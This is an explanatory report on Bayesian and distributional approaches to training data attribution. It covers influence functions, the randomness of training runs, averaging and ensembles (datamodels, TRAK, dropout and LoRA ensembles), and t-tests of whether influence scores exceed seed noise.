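# Bayesian and distributional approaches to training data attribution

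## What training data attribution asks, and why training is random

Training data attribution studies how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. For a given output, such as a photograph's label or a completed sentence, an attribution method scores each training example by its contribution. Researchers use these scores to trace errors to faulty data, find mislabelled examples and choose what to train on. Most methods aim to answer a counterfactual question, namely how the model would behave if it had trained without a given example.

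In simple models, attribution can give a clear answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, fitted a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They first removed 20 children who had not returned, so three of the four children left in the data had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, by their attribution scores. The problem was hard to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

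Logistic regression with the usual regularisation has a single best solution, so "the model without this example" refers to one model. A neural network has no single best solution, and two training runs on identical data produce different models. The same phrase can then refer to any of a range of models.

### The leave-one-out effect

Call the training set D, with N examples, and let θ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The query z_q is the test input or behaviour to explain. The measurement f(z_q, θ) is a number read off the trained model, most often its loss on the query, which is high when the prediction is bad. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z_m is the change in the measurement after retraining without it:

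$$\tau(z_q, z_m) = f(z_q, \theta(D \setminus z_m)) - f(z_q, \theta(D))$$

If the measurement is a loss, a positive effect means the example helped, because removing it raises the loss. Some papers use the opposite sign convention. Computing the effect for every example takes N retrainings, which is impractical for a large model, so researchers have mostly worked on approximations.

### Influence functions

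The best-known approximation comes from robust statistics. Instead of deleting the example, it changes the example's weight in the training loss by a tiny amount ε and asks how the solution moves. Let J(θ) be the average loss over the training set and L(z_m, θ) the loss on the one example. The reweighted solution θ(ε) minimises J(θ) + εL(z_m, θ), and at a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

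Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z_m, θ). Removing the example amounts to setting ε = −1/N, and the chain rule carries the result through to the measurement:

$$\tau(z_q, z_m) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(z_q, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta)$$

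This is the influence function estimate (many papers drop the 1/N). It is large when the example moves the weights in a direction that also changes the measurement. Directions of low curvature count for more because the rest of the data constrains the weights only weakly along them.

The derivation needs J to have one minimum, which shifts smoothly as ε changes, and it needs H to be invertible. Koh and Liang guarantee both by assuming a strictly convex loss. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. They often have more weights than training examples, which leaves many equally good minima and directions in which H has zero curvature. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, at a point where some curvatures can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that in modern networks H is singular or indefinite, and the plain formula is undefined.

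The standard repair is damping, which replaces H by H + λI for some positive number λ. This adds λ to every curvature, and a large enough λ makes the matrix invertible. Damping also changes what the formula estimates, because it is equivalent to adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², on distance from the trained weights θ*. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch between influence functions and real retraining into five parts. Most of it came from the damping penalty, from stopping before convergence, and from the difference between restarting at the trained weights and restarting at fresh random ones. The linear approximation and the error in solving for H⁻¹ contributed at least ten times less for most networks. They concluded that the damped formula accurately estimates where the model's weights would go if one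 reduced the example's weight in the training loss while keeping the model close to its present weights and predictions, rather than the result of real retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets influence functions the same way for language models. At that scale H is far too big to store or invert, so practitioners use a structured approximation such as EK-FAC.

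So a damped influence function describes models close to one trained model. Koh and Liang's test on a small convolutional network fits this reading. Predicted and actual loss changes had a correlation of 0.86, but Koh and Liang measured the actual changes by removing the example and continuing training from the existing weights. The result is good evidence about nearby models but little evidence about models retrained from scratch.

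### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation does not require the weights to be at a minimum. It treats training as a finite sequence of updates, in which each update that uses z_m adds a multiple of its gradient to the weights. If we scale that contribution by 1 + ε wherever it occurs, the final weights become a function of ε, which we can differentiate step by step with the chain rule. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this derivative accounts for details that influence functions miss, such as the learning rate, early stopping and when the example appeared. The method is computationally demanding because working backwards through training requires the intermediate state of every step, although one can also carry the derivative forward alongside the weights. In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew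 of no exact application to a network of more than 300,000 weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, have since computed the exact derivative for a training run of the language model Gemma-2B. Each derivative is specific to the training run for which it was computed.

### Where the randomness comes from

A training run makes many random choices. It draws the starting weights from a probability distribution and shuffles the data into small batches. Image models commonly train on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each picture (augmentation), and some networks switch off random units at each step (dropout). A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes all these choices. In this report, "seed" means the choices themselves, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data.

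 Graphics processors add a further source, since they may carry out the same sum in a different order each time.

Even a small source of randomness can affect the trained model, because training amplifies small differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.158 percentage points across 4,000 image-classifier runs that differed only in their starting weights. Varying the starting weights, data order and augmentation together gave 0.160. Slightly changing a single starting weight was enough to make pairs of briefly trained networks disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions. Removing one source of randomness therefore barely narrows the spread.

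Language models also vary from run to run. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss for a model with 300 million weights was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. These figures are rough because each comes from five runs, but if the two sources were independent and their variances added, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions themselves and finds that models trained with different seeds agree better on frequent words and function words than on rare words and content words. This is a problem for attribution because the query is often a specific fact or name.

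Fixing the seed does not always make a training run repeatable. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all randomness removed from the algorithm, repeated runs were identical on a CPU, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a remedy for the software library tested there, a deterministic mode that reduces speed by about 15%.

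The invented figures below show how training randomness changes a leave-one-out effect. Each row compares two runs with the same seed, one with the example and one without it.

| Seed | Query loss with the example | Query loss without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.431 | +0.019 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.425 | −0.012 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.414 | +0.009 |
| 4 | 0.428 | 0.407 | −0.021 |
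| 5 | 0.419 | 0.435 | +0.016 |
| Mean | 0.420 | 0.422 | +0.002 |

The example looks helpful if we run only seed 1 and harmful if we run only seed 4. The average effect is +0.002, with a standard error of about 0.008, so five pairs of runs are too few to determine even its sign. If the true average were 0.002, reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take roughly 300 pairs of runs, for one example and one query. Real effects vary in size, but experiments with real networks have often found the noise larger than the effect.

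### The retraining distribution and the posterior

We can make the question precise again by treating training as a draw from a probability distribution. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) write μ_D for the retraining distribution, where μ_D(A) is the probability that training on D ends with weights in the set A. Taking the measurement on each possible model gives a distribution of measurements, and the "with" column in the table is a sample of five from it. Deleting an example from D changes the retraining distribution, so the leave-one-out effect becomes a comparison between the distributions with and without that example.

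Bayesian statistics also puts a distribution over weights, the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior p(θ) expresses which weights are plausible before seeing any data, and the likelihood p(D | θ) measures how well particular weights fit the data. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats models from different seeds, together with the last few checkpoints of each run, as samples from the posterior.

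Treating the retraining distribution as a Bayesian posterior is an interpretation, because the two are different objects. The retraining distribution depends on the training algorithm, while the posterior is defined by the prior and the likelihood. In a linear regression with a unique least-squares solution and an exact solver, every run returns the same coefficients, so the retraining distribution is a single point, but the posterior still has some width because the data are limited. Similarly, halving the number of training steps for a neural network changes the retraining distribution but not the posterior. Some algorithms do aim to sample from the posterior, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which does so by adding noise to the gradient steps. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to sample from the posterior, so a result about one distribution needs a further argument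 before it applies to the other.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually grade attribution methods against real retraining with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The evaluator draws many random subsets, each containing the same fraction of the training data, and retrains the model on each one. The attribution method predicts the measurement for a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual measurements across the subsets, usually averaged over many queries. A value of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

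Park and colleagues defined the LDS as if each subset led to one definite model, though they noted that the output is often a random variable. Bae, Lin and colleagues added an average over seeds to the formula and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each of 100 subsets. Averaging matters because seed noise in the measured outputs lowers the score of even a perfect method. The LDS also tests predictions about removing many examples at once, whose joint effect is easier to detect than the effect of one. When Bae, Lin and colleagues used subsets that left out a single example, the LDS dropped significantly. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that the attribution score for any one example is right.

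### Two questions that divide the field

Attribution can be about the training procedure or about one trained model. Someone choosing data for a future run cares about the procedure, so they need only the bottom row of the table. Someone investigating a model already in use may want to know what an example did to that model. Ilyas and Engstrom defend this second aim. They split a method's expected squared error into the distance between its prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can reduce, and the variance of outcomes across seeds, which no method can reduce. Fixing the seed removes this variance, so a method could predict the +0.019 in the first row. However, effects measured with one seed may not hold for others. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that rankings of individual blocks of training text predicted the results of retraining within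 a run but were almost uncorrelated between seeds.

Those who choose the procedure must still decide whether to treat its randomness as noise or as part of the answer. Averaging over seeds treats it as measurement error, which more runs reduce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that the training data affect the whole distribution of outcomes, so removing an example can make training much less predictable while barely changing the average. In the table, the losses without the example would then vary far more widely around 0.42, and a method that compared only the means would give the example a score near zero.

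## Averaging influence over many training runs

If each seed gives a different leave-one-out effect, a natural remedy is to define influence as the average. Write ξ for the seed and θ(D, ξ) for the weights that result from training on D with that seed. The expected leave-one-out effect is

$$\bar\tau(z_q, z_m) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(z_q, \theta(D \setminus z_m, \xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(z_q, \theta(D, \xi))\big]$$

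The average influence depends only on the dataset and the training procedure, so two researchers who use different seeds are estimating the same quantity. They do not need to pair runs with and without the example, because the average influence is the difference between the averages of the two groups. This is useful because deleting an example can change which examples share a batch from then on, so even two runs with the same seed may have little in common. For someone who will retrain with a fresh seed, the average is also the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

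The drawback of averaging is that it requires many training runs. In the invented example with five seeds, it would have taken about 300 pairs of runs to determine the effect of one training example on one query, and real datasets have thousands or millions of examples.

### One pool of runs for every example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to share the runs. They were testing a theory of why networks memorise odd-looking images. According to the theory, many kinds of image are so rare that the training set holds only one of them, and memorising that one image helps the network with similar images in the test set. To look for such pairs they needed the influence of every training image on every test image. For a test image x with label y, they defined the influence of training example i as

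$$\mathrm{infl}(i, x) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(D)}[h(x) = y] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(D \setminus i)}[h(x) = y]$$

Here A is the training algorithm, h is the model it returns, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Each probability is the average of a score that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so influence is the expected leave-one-out effect with the sign reversed, and a positive value means that the example helps. Memorization is the influence of an example on itself. It is near 1 if models label the example correctly only when they have trained on it, and near 0 if the rest of the data is enough.

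Estimating the second probability directly takes a separate batch of runs for each example. For a standard deviation of σ, each batch needs on the order of 1/σ² runs, so n examples need n/σ². With 50,000 images and σ = 0.1, that comes to about 5 million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead proceeded as follows:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of the n examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
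3. For a given training example, sort the models into those whose subset included it and those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the second group's rate of correct answers on the query from the first group's.

The same models are reused for every training example, with only the sorting in step 3 changing, so the number of runs no longer grows with the number of examples. In most of their experiments, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on 70% subsets, so about 2,800 had seen any given image and about 1,200 had not. The other images and the seeds varied at random in both groups, so their effects added noise but did not favour either group. If p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error is at most 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t), plus a term that is negligible here. With p = 0.3 and t = 4,000, the bound is 0.0012, which corresponds to an error of about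 0.035 in the influence.

An error of that size is small enough for the estimator to find large influences. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has about five million pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which the training image was memorised and had an influence of at least 0.15. When they repeated the search with two pools of 2,000 runs each, they got lists of 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other. They then deleted all the training images in the pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. These results are good evidence that large average influences exist and that the estimator finds them, but they provide little information about the millions of other pairs, most of whose influences are probably smaller than the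 estimation error.

Using random subsets also changes the estimated quantity slightly. The estimator measures what an example adds to a random 70% of the data, while the leave-one-out effect measures the result of removing it from the full dataset. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs. Removing the first from the full set changes little because the second remains. In a 70% subset, though, the second is missing about 30% of the time, and including the first then makes a real difference. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect but leave fewer models trained without the example.

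Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but it found only 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last step removed little of its effect. Model variants that share part of their training to save compute can miss an example's influence if the example had its effect in that shared part.

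### Averaging the scores of other methods

One can also average the scores of methods that don't retrain on subsets. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, argued for this after finding that scores from single models often disagreed. They trained a small network to distinguish two handwritten digits (from MNIST) or two handwritten letters (from CoMNIST), using about 1,000 training examples per task. For every test image, they scored all the training examples with two models that differed in starting weights and data order, and correlated the two sets of scores. They then repeated the comparison with scores averaged over two separate groups of 20 models.

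| Method | MNIST, single models | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single models | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.944 |

Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient, and TracIn adds up such products over checkpoints saved during training. Averaging over training runs made both much more consistent. It did not help influence functions, and it helped leave-one-out retraining only on MNIST. The rank correlation there rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, so a few examples with large effects probably account for most of the improvement.

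A rough calculation shows why 20 models can be far too few. Suppose each model's score for a training example is a fixed value plus independent noise, and let v be the noise variance divided by the variance of the fixed values across training examples. Two separate averages, each over E models, then have a correlation of 1/(1 + v/E). A correlation of 0.004 between single models implies that v is about 250. Averages over 20 models would then correlate at about 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 would take more than 2,000 models per average. The 0.004 is uncertain, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

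K and Søgaard recommend expected scores because people use attribution to decide which data to remove, and removal means training a new model. If the scores hold for only one model, removing the top-scoring examples may not change the next model as intended. This is a strong argument for checking stability, but a stable score can still be wrong. For example, a method that returned the same scores for every model would be perfectly stable. K and Søgaard also added a small trigger pattern to some training images, mislabeled them, and checked whether each method attributed the resulting errors to those images. On CoMNIST, Grad-Dot failed this test although its averages were stable.

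### Datamodels and TRAK

The work on datamodels treats the average as something to predict. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, also trained a pool of models on random subsets, but they fitted a regression to the results. For one query, a datamodel predicts the measurement after training on a subset S′ by adding up a weight for each example that S′ contains:

$$g(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

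The weight w_i is the example's attribution score. The measured quantity is the margin, the network's raw output for the correct class minus its highest raw output for any other class. Two training runs on the same subset give different margins, but the datamodel makes one prediction per subset, so the best it can do is predict the average margin.

For CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. At 17 seconds each, this took about 1,400 hours of GPU time, or roughly a week on a machine with eight GPUs. They tested the predictions on new subsets, training 100 networks on each and averaging the margins. Predicted and actual averages had a correlation above 0.99, but that figure pools all the test images, and differences between easy and hard images raise it. Predicting the effect of deletions is more relevant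 to attribution. When they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images, the predicted and actual changes in the average margin had a correlation of 0.96.

Datamodels are closely related to Feldman and Zhang's estimator, which compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with half-size subsets and unlimited runs, this estimator gives the same scores, up to a constant factor, as an ordinary least-squares datamodel of correctness. Their own datamodels instead predict margins, which carry more information than correctness, and add a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 training runs predicted new outcomes worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 runs with it.

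The scores still depend on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. A large subset nearly always contains plenty of similar photographs, so the margin hardly varies and no single image gets much weight. Small subsets sometimes contain few of these photographs, so each one gets more weight. An expected influence is therefore an average over both seeds and a chosen range of datasets, and anyone reporting one should give the subset size.

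TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced together with the LDS, aims at similar predictions with far fewer runs. It approximates the trained network by a linear function of its weights, so that each example is represented by its gradient. It then multiplies these long gradient vectors by a random matrix, which compresses them to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving their dot products. Training now resembles a logistic regression, for which statisticians have a standard approximation to the leave-one-out effect. The scores for one model are

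$$\tau(z_q) = \phi(z_q)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

where φ(z_q) is the query's compressed gradient, Φ stacks those of the training examples, and Q is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each training example, one minus the probability the model gives to its correct label. TRAK computes these quantities for several models, each trained on a random half of the data. It averages the Q matrices, averages the rest of the expression separately, and multiplies the two averages. Finally it sets small scores to zero.

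Park and colleagues average over models because the training data cannot explain differences between models trained on the same data. On a two-class version of CIFAR, averaging raised the LDS from 0.096 with one model to about 0.5 with 100. Across their experiments, TRAK was nearly as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

They also tested ways to build the ensemble with less training. On CIFAR-10, 100 independently trained models gave an LDS of 0.355. Using the last 20 checkpoints from each of five runs gave 0.329 with a twentieth of the training. Stopping training early worked less well. In a separate test with 100 models, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 passes through the data, 0.204 after five and 0.100 after one.

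### Two kinds of noise

The averages described so far remove two different kinds of noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate them with two equations. For a fixed query and a training subset S, the measurement after retraining and the attribution method's prediction are

$$f(S, \xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S, \xi), \qquad g(S, \zeta) = G(S) + \gamma(S, \zeta)$$

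F(S) is the average measurement over seeds, and ε is the deviation of one run from that average. G(S) is the average prediction of the attribution method, and γ is the deviation of one prediction from that average. ζ stands for everything random in the method, such as the seed of the model whose gradients it uses, the random matrix in TRAK, or the labels EK-FAC samples to estimate curvature.

Retraining several times on the same subset and averaging the results reduces ε. Researchers usually do this when they compute an LDS, though Vary and colleagues show how to correct the LDS for ε with only two runs per subset. Datamodels use one run per subset, and the regression averages out ε across many subsets. Averaging the scores of several models reduces γ, which is the purpose of the ensembles in TRAK and in the work of K and Søgaard. Neither kind of averaging brings G closer to F, so if a method's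 linear approximation is poor, an ensemble converges on the average of its poor predictions.

### Cheaper ensembles

Most of the computation for an ensemble goes into training its members. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two substitutes for independent training runs, mainly with TRAK.

The first method applies dropout after training. It starts with a small number I of models trained in the usual way. For each model, it draws D random masks, each of which switches off a different 10% of the units in certain layers. It then computes attribution scores with each masked network and combines them as if they came from I × D separate models. The masks add no training time and no weights to store. On small image classifiers, five models with masks had a higher LDS than 25 independent models without them. On a network that generates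 piano music, one model with masks did better than ten without.

The masks add to the serving time, the time needed to compute scores after training. TRAK needs a gradient for every training example, and each mask repeats that work. Deng and colleagues therefore tried a forward-only variant of TRAK that uses the masked networks only for the Q matrices, which need the model's predictions but no gradients, and takes all the gradients from the unmasked models. Serving time fell by about half with a similar LDS. Memory use rose because the variant keeps intermediate results. For the music model with 25 masks, peak memory was 3,421 megabytes instead of 538.

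The second substitute uses LoRA, which adapts a trained network by training small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Deng and colleagues trained a base music model for 10 passes through the data, half the usual number. They then attached several sets of LoRA matrices, called adapters, and trained each for another 10 passes on its own random half of the data. Each adapter, combined with the base model, counts as one member of the ensemble. Scoring is faster because it uses gradients for fewer weights. One base model with three adapters reached about the same LDS as five independent models, with 78.4% less training time, 60.5% less serving time and 79.6% fewer weights to store.

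The costs follow simple formulas, in which L is the number of adapters per base model and each T is the time for one unit of the work:

| Ensemble | Training time | Serving time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | I × T(full training) | I × T(scoring) |
| Dropout masks | I × T(full training) | I × D × T(scoring) |
| Dropout, forward-only | I × T(full training) | I × T(scoring) + I × (D − 1) × T(predictions only) |
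| LoRA adapters | I × T(base training) + I × L × T(adapter training) | I × L × T(adapter scoring) |

Not all of the improvement came from having different networks. TRAK draws a new random matrix each time it computes scores, so 25 masks also bring 25 new matrices. Deng and colleagues tested this on a small digit classifier by drawing new matrices with dropout switched off. The LDS was:

| Scores computed with each trained model | 1 model | 3 models | 5 models |
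|---|---|---|---|
| One random matrix, no dropout | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25 random matrices, no dropout | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 random matrices with 25 dropout masks | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

With five models, new matrices alone account for about 60% of the gain. That part of the noise comes from TRAK's compression step, not from the randomness of training.

Masks on one model also share that model's peculiarities. Suppose the noise in a score has a part shared by all masks of a model, with variance a, and a part that changes from mask to mask, with variance b. The average over I models with D masks each then has variance a/I + b/(ID). Adding masks shrinks only the second term, and reducing the first takes more training runs. The results on the digit classifier fit this pattern. Using 25 masks on one model gave an LDS of 0.316, while using 10 masks on each of three models gave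 0.399 with only slightly more scoring work.

These results date from 2024, and the largest network had 13 million weights. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduced ASTRA, a more accurate way of computing the H⁻¹ term in influence functions. It reported that ASTRA gained more from ensembling, possibly because the choice of model accounts for a larger share of the remaining error when the approximation is better. *Daunce* (2025) also avoids independent training runs, by making many slightly perturbed copies of one model. Its score is the covariance, across the copies, between the loss on the training example and the loss on the query. The method needs no access to gradients and has worked on OpenAI's GPT models, whose weights are not public.

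### How large an ensemble needs to be

Vary and colleagues also give a rule for how much an ensemble can gain from more members. The derivation is short. Averaging E independent members leaves the covariance between predictions and outcomes unchanged on average, because γ has mean zero and is independent of the retraining. The variance of the averaged prediction across subsets is the variance of G plus the variance of γ divided by E. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

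$$\rho_E = \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1 + c/E}}, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\zeta[\mathrm{Var}_S(\gamma)]}{\mathrm{Var}_S(G)}$$

Here ρ_∞ is the correlation that an infinitely large ensemble would reach, and c is the attribution method's noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio is how much one member's predictions vary across subsets because of noise, divided by how much the average prediction varies because the data change.

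Two members are enough to estimate c. When we subtract one member's predictions from the other's, G cancels and only noise is left. Suppose the difference has a variance of 6 across subsets. Each member contributes half, so the noise variance is 3. If the average of the two members has a variance of 2.5, then 3/2 = 1.5 of this is noise and the remaining 1.0 is signal, so c = 3. Suppose also that the two-member ensemble has a correlation of 0.38 with the retrained outcomes, after correction for retraining noise. The limit is then 0.38 × √(1 + 3/2) ≈ 0.60, and the rule gives the following forecasts:

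| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast correlation | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Most of the gain comes from the first members added. An ensemble needs about 9c members (28 in this example) to reach 95% of the limit and about 49c (nearly 150) to reach 99%. The value of c depends only on the attribution scores, because the prediction for a subset is a sum of scores. One can therefore calculate how close an ensemble is to its limit without retraining any models on subsets, although finding the limit itself does require retraining.

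The rule applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the LDS uses ranks, so Vary and colleagues convert between the two with a formula that holds when predictions and outcomes are jointly Gaussian. They tested the forecasts on CIFAR-10 image classification, the QNLI language task, and Wikipedia text from WikiText-2, measuring outcomes with 12,000 retrained models for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of the others. Forecasts from two members came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK with one model per member on CIFAR-10, where the scores were so noisy that the forecast needed five members.

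This makes it much easier to choose an ensemble size, within two limits. The rule assumes independent members, so if all the members are masks of one trained model, the forecast describes the average over that model's masks rather than over training runs. The language models in these tests also all started from the same pretrained weights. For WikiText-2, the seed controlled only the data order and dropout during fine-tuning, so the average leaves out the randomness of pretraining.

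### What a mean leaves out

Training examples can also have the same mean influence but behave very differently. *f-INE* (2025) describes two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only with probability 0.1, so the average effect is the same. Someone who retrains once and wants a sure improvement should remove the first. Someone who trains ten models and keeps the best should remove the second, since there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will show the full gain. *f-INE* concludes that no single number, including the mean, can rank examples by influence for every purpose.

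The objection is correct, but changing the measurement answers part of it. Anyone who knows how they will use the models can average the quantity that matters to them, such as the accuracy of the best of ten models, or a measurement that equals 1 when the loss exceeds a danger level and 0 otherwise. With a yes-or-no measurement like the one Feldman and Zhang used, the mean is the probability of a correct answer, which determines the whole distribution for a single query.

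When nobody knows in advance which feature of the distribution will change, there is a reason to compare whole distributions, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do. A pool of models trained on random subsets is less useful for this, because the models differ in their data as well as their seeds. If we compare the mean of the models trained with an example to the mean of those trained without it, the variation from the other examples averages out. If we compare spreads, that variation remains in both groups and can hide a change in the randomness of training itself.

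## Testing whether an influence score exceeds training noise

K and Søgaard recommended averaging attribution scores over training runs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the average is not enough because it doesn't show how much a training example's effect on a query varies between runs. They therefore also measure this variation, and trust attribution only where the effect exceeds the noise.

### The score as a random variable

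In their Bayesian reading, training on D gives a posterior over weights, and a trained model is one draw from it. Removing the example z_m changes the posterior. The leave-one-out effect is then a difference between two random draws:

$$\tau(z_q, z_m) = L(z_q, \theta') - L(z_q, \theta), \qquad \theta' \sim p(\theta \mid D \setminus z_m), \quad \theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)$$

Here L is the loss on the query. People usually want to explain a particular model, so one could hold θ fixed, but θ′ would still be random. Nguyen and colleagues also treat the scores from influence functions and similar methods as random.

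Suppose we have T models trained without the example, with query losses a₁, …, a_T, and T models trained with it, with query losses b₁, …, b_T. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the mean and variance of the effect as

$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(a_t - b_t), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tau] = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t,t'}\big(a_t - b_{t'} - \bar\tau\big)^2$$

The variance formula compares every model in one group with every model in the other, which gives T² differences. A Student t-test then asks whether the mean effect differs from zero. Ignoring its sign, the test statistic is

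$$t = \frac{|\bar\tau|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_s[\tau]/T^2}}$$

where Var_s is the same variance with T² − 1 in place of T² in the denominator. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if the true mean effect were zero. Nguyen and colleagues read a large p-value as a sign that noise dominates, and they call a pair "low-noise" if its p-value is at most 0.05.

### Fifty samples from ten training runs

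Sampling from the exact posterior of a neural network is very difficult, so Nguyen and colleagues combined two common substitutes: separate training runs (a deep ensemble) and the last few checkpoints of each run (stochastic weight averaging). They trained with ten seeds and saved the weights after each of the last five epochs (passes through the data), which gave T = 50 sets of weights.

The ten runs had different starting weights in one version of the experiment, while in the other they shared starting weights and differed only in data order. To remove a training example, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the runs from the same starting weights with that example's loss set to zero.

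Doing this for every training example takes about 1,500 runs with 150 examples and ten seeds, so the datasets had to be small. The MNIST experiments used three digit classes, with 150 training and 900 test images, or 135,000 train-test pairs. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500 training and 500 test images, or 250,000 pairs. The main model was a network with two convolutional layers. The experiments also included a three-layer version and a pretrained vision transformer, a larger type of image model, adapted with LoRA.

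The table gives p-values averaged over all pairs. Grad-Cos is Grad-Dot with both gradients scaled to length one.

| Model and data | What varies | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | Data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
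| Two-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |
| Vision transformer, MNIST | Data order | 0.786 | 0.369 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.777 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.522 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often hides the effect of a single example, even when one measures it by retraining. Low-noise pairs were rare but appeared in all the experiments that varied the two-layer network's starting weights. They were practically absent for the vision transformer.

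On MNIST, the effects were much more consistent when only the data order varied, from which Nguyen and colleagues infer that the starting weights are the larger source of variation. In the larger networks discussed earlier, by contrast, removing one source of randomness barely narrowed the spread. The short training may partly explain the difference. With 150 images in batches of 32, each epoch has five updates, so differences from data order have only 75 updates to grow over 15 epochs. All ten runs shared one set of starting weights, so the p-value of 0.025 applies only to that set.

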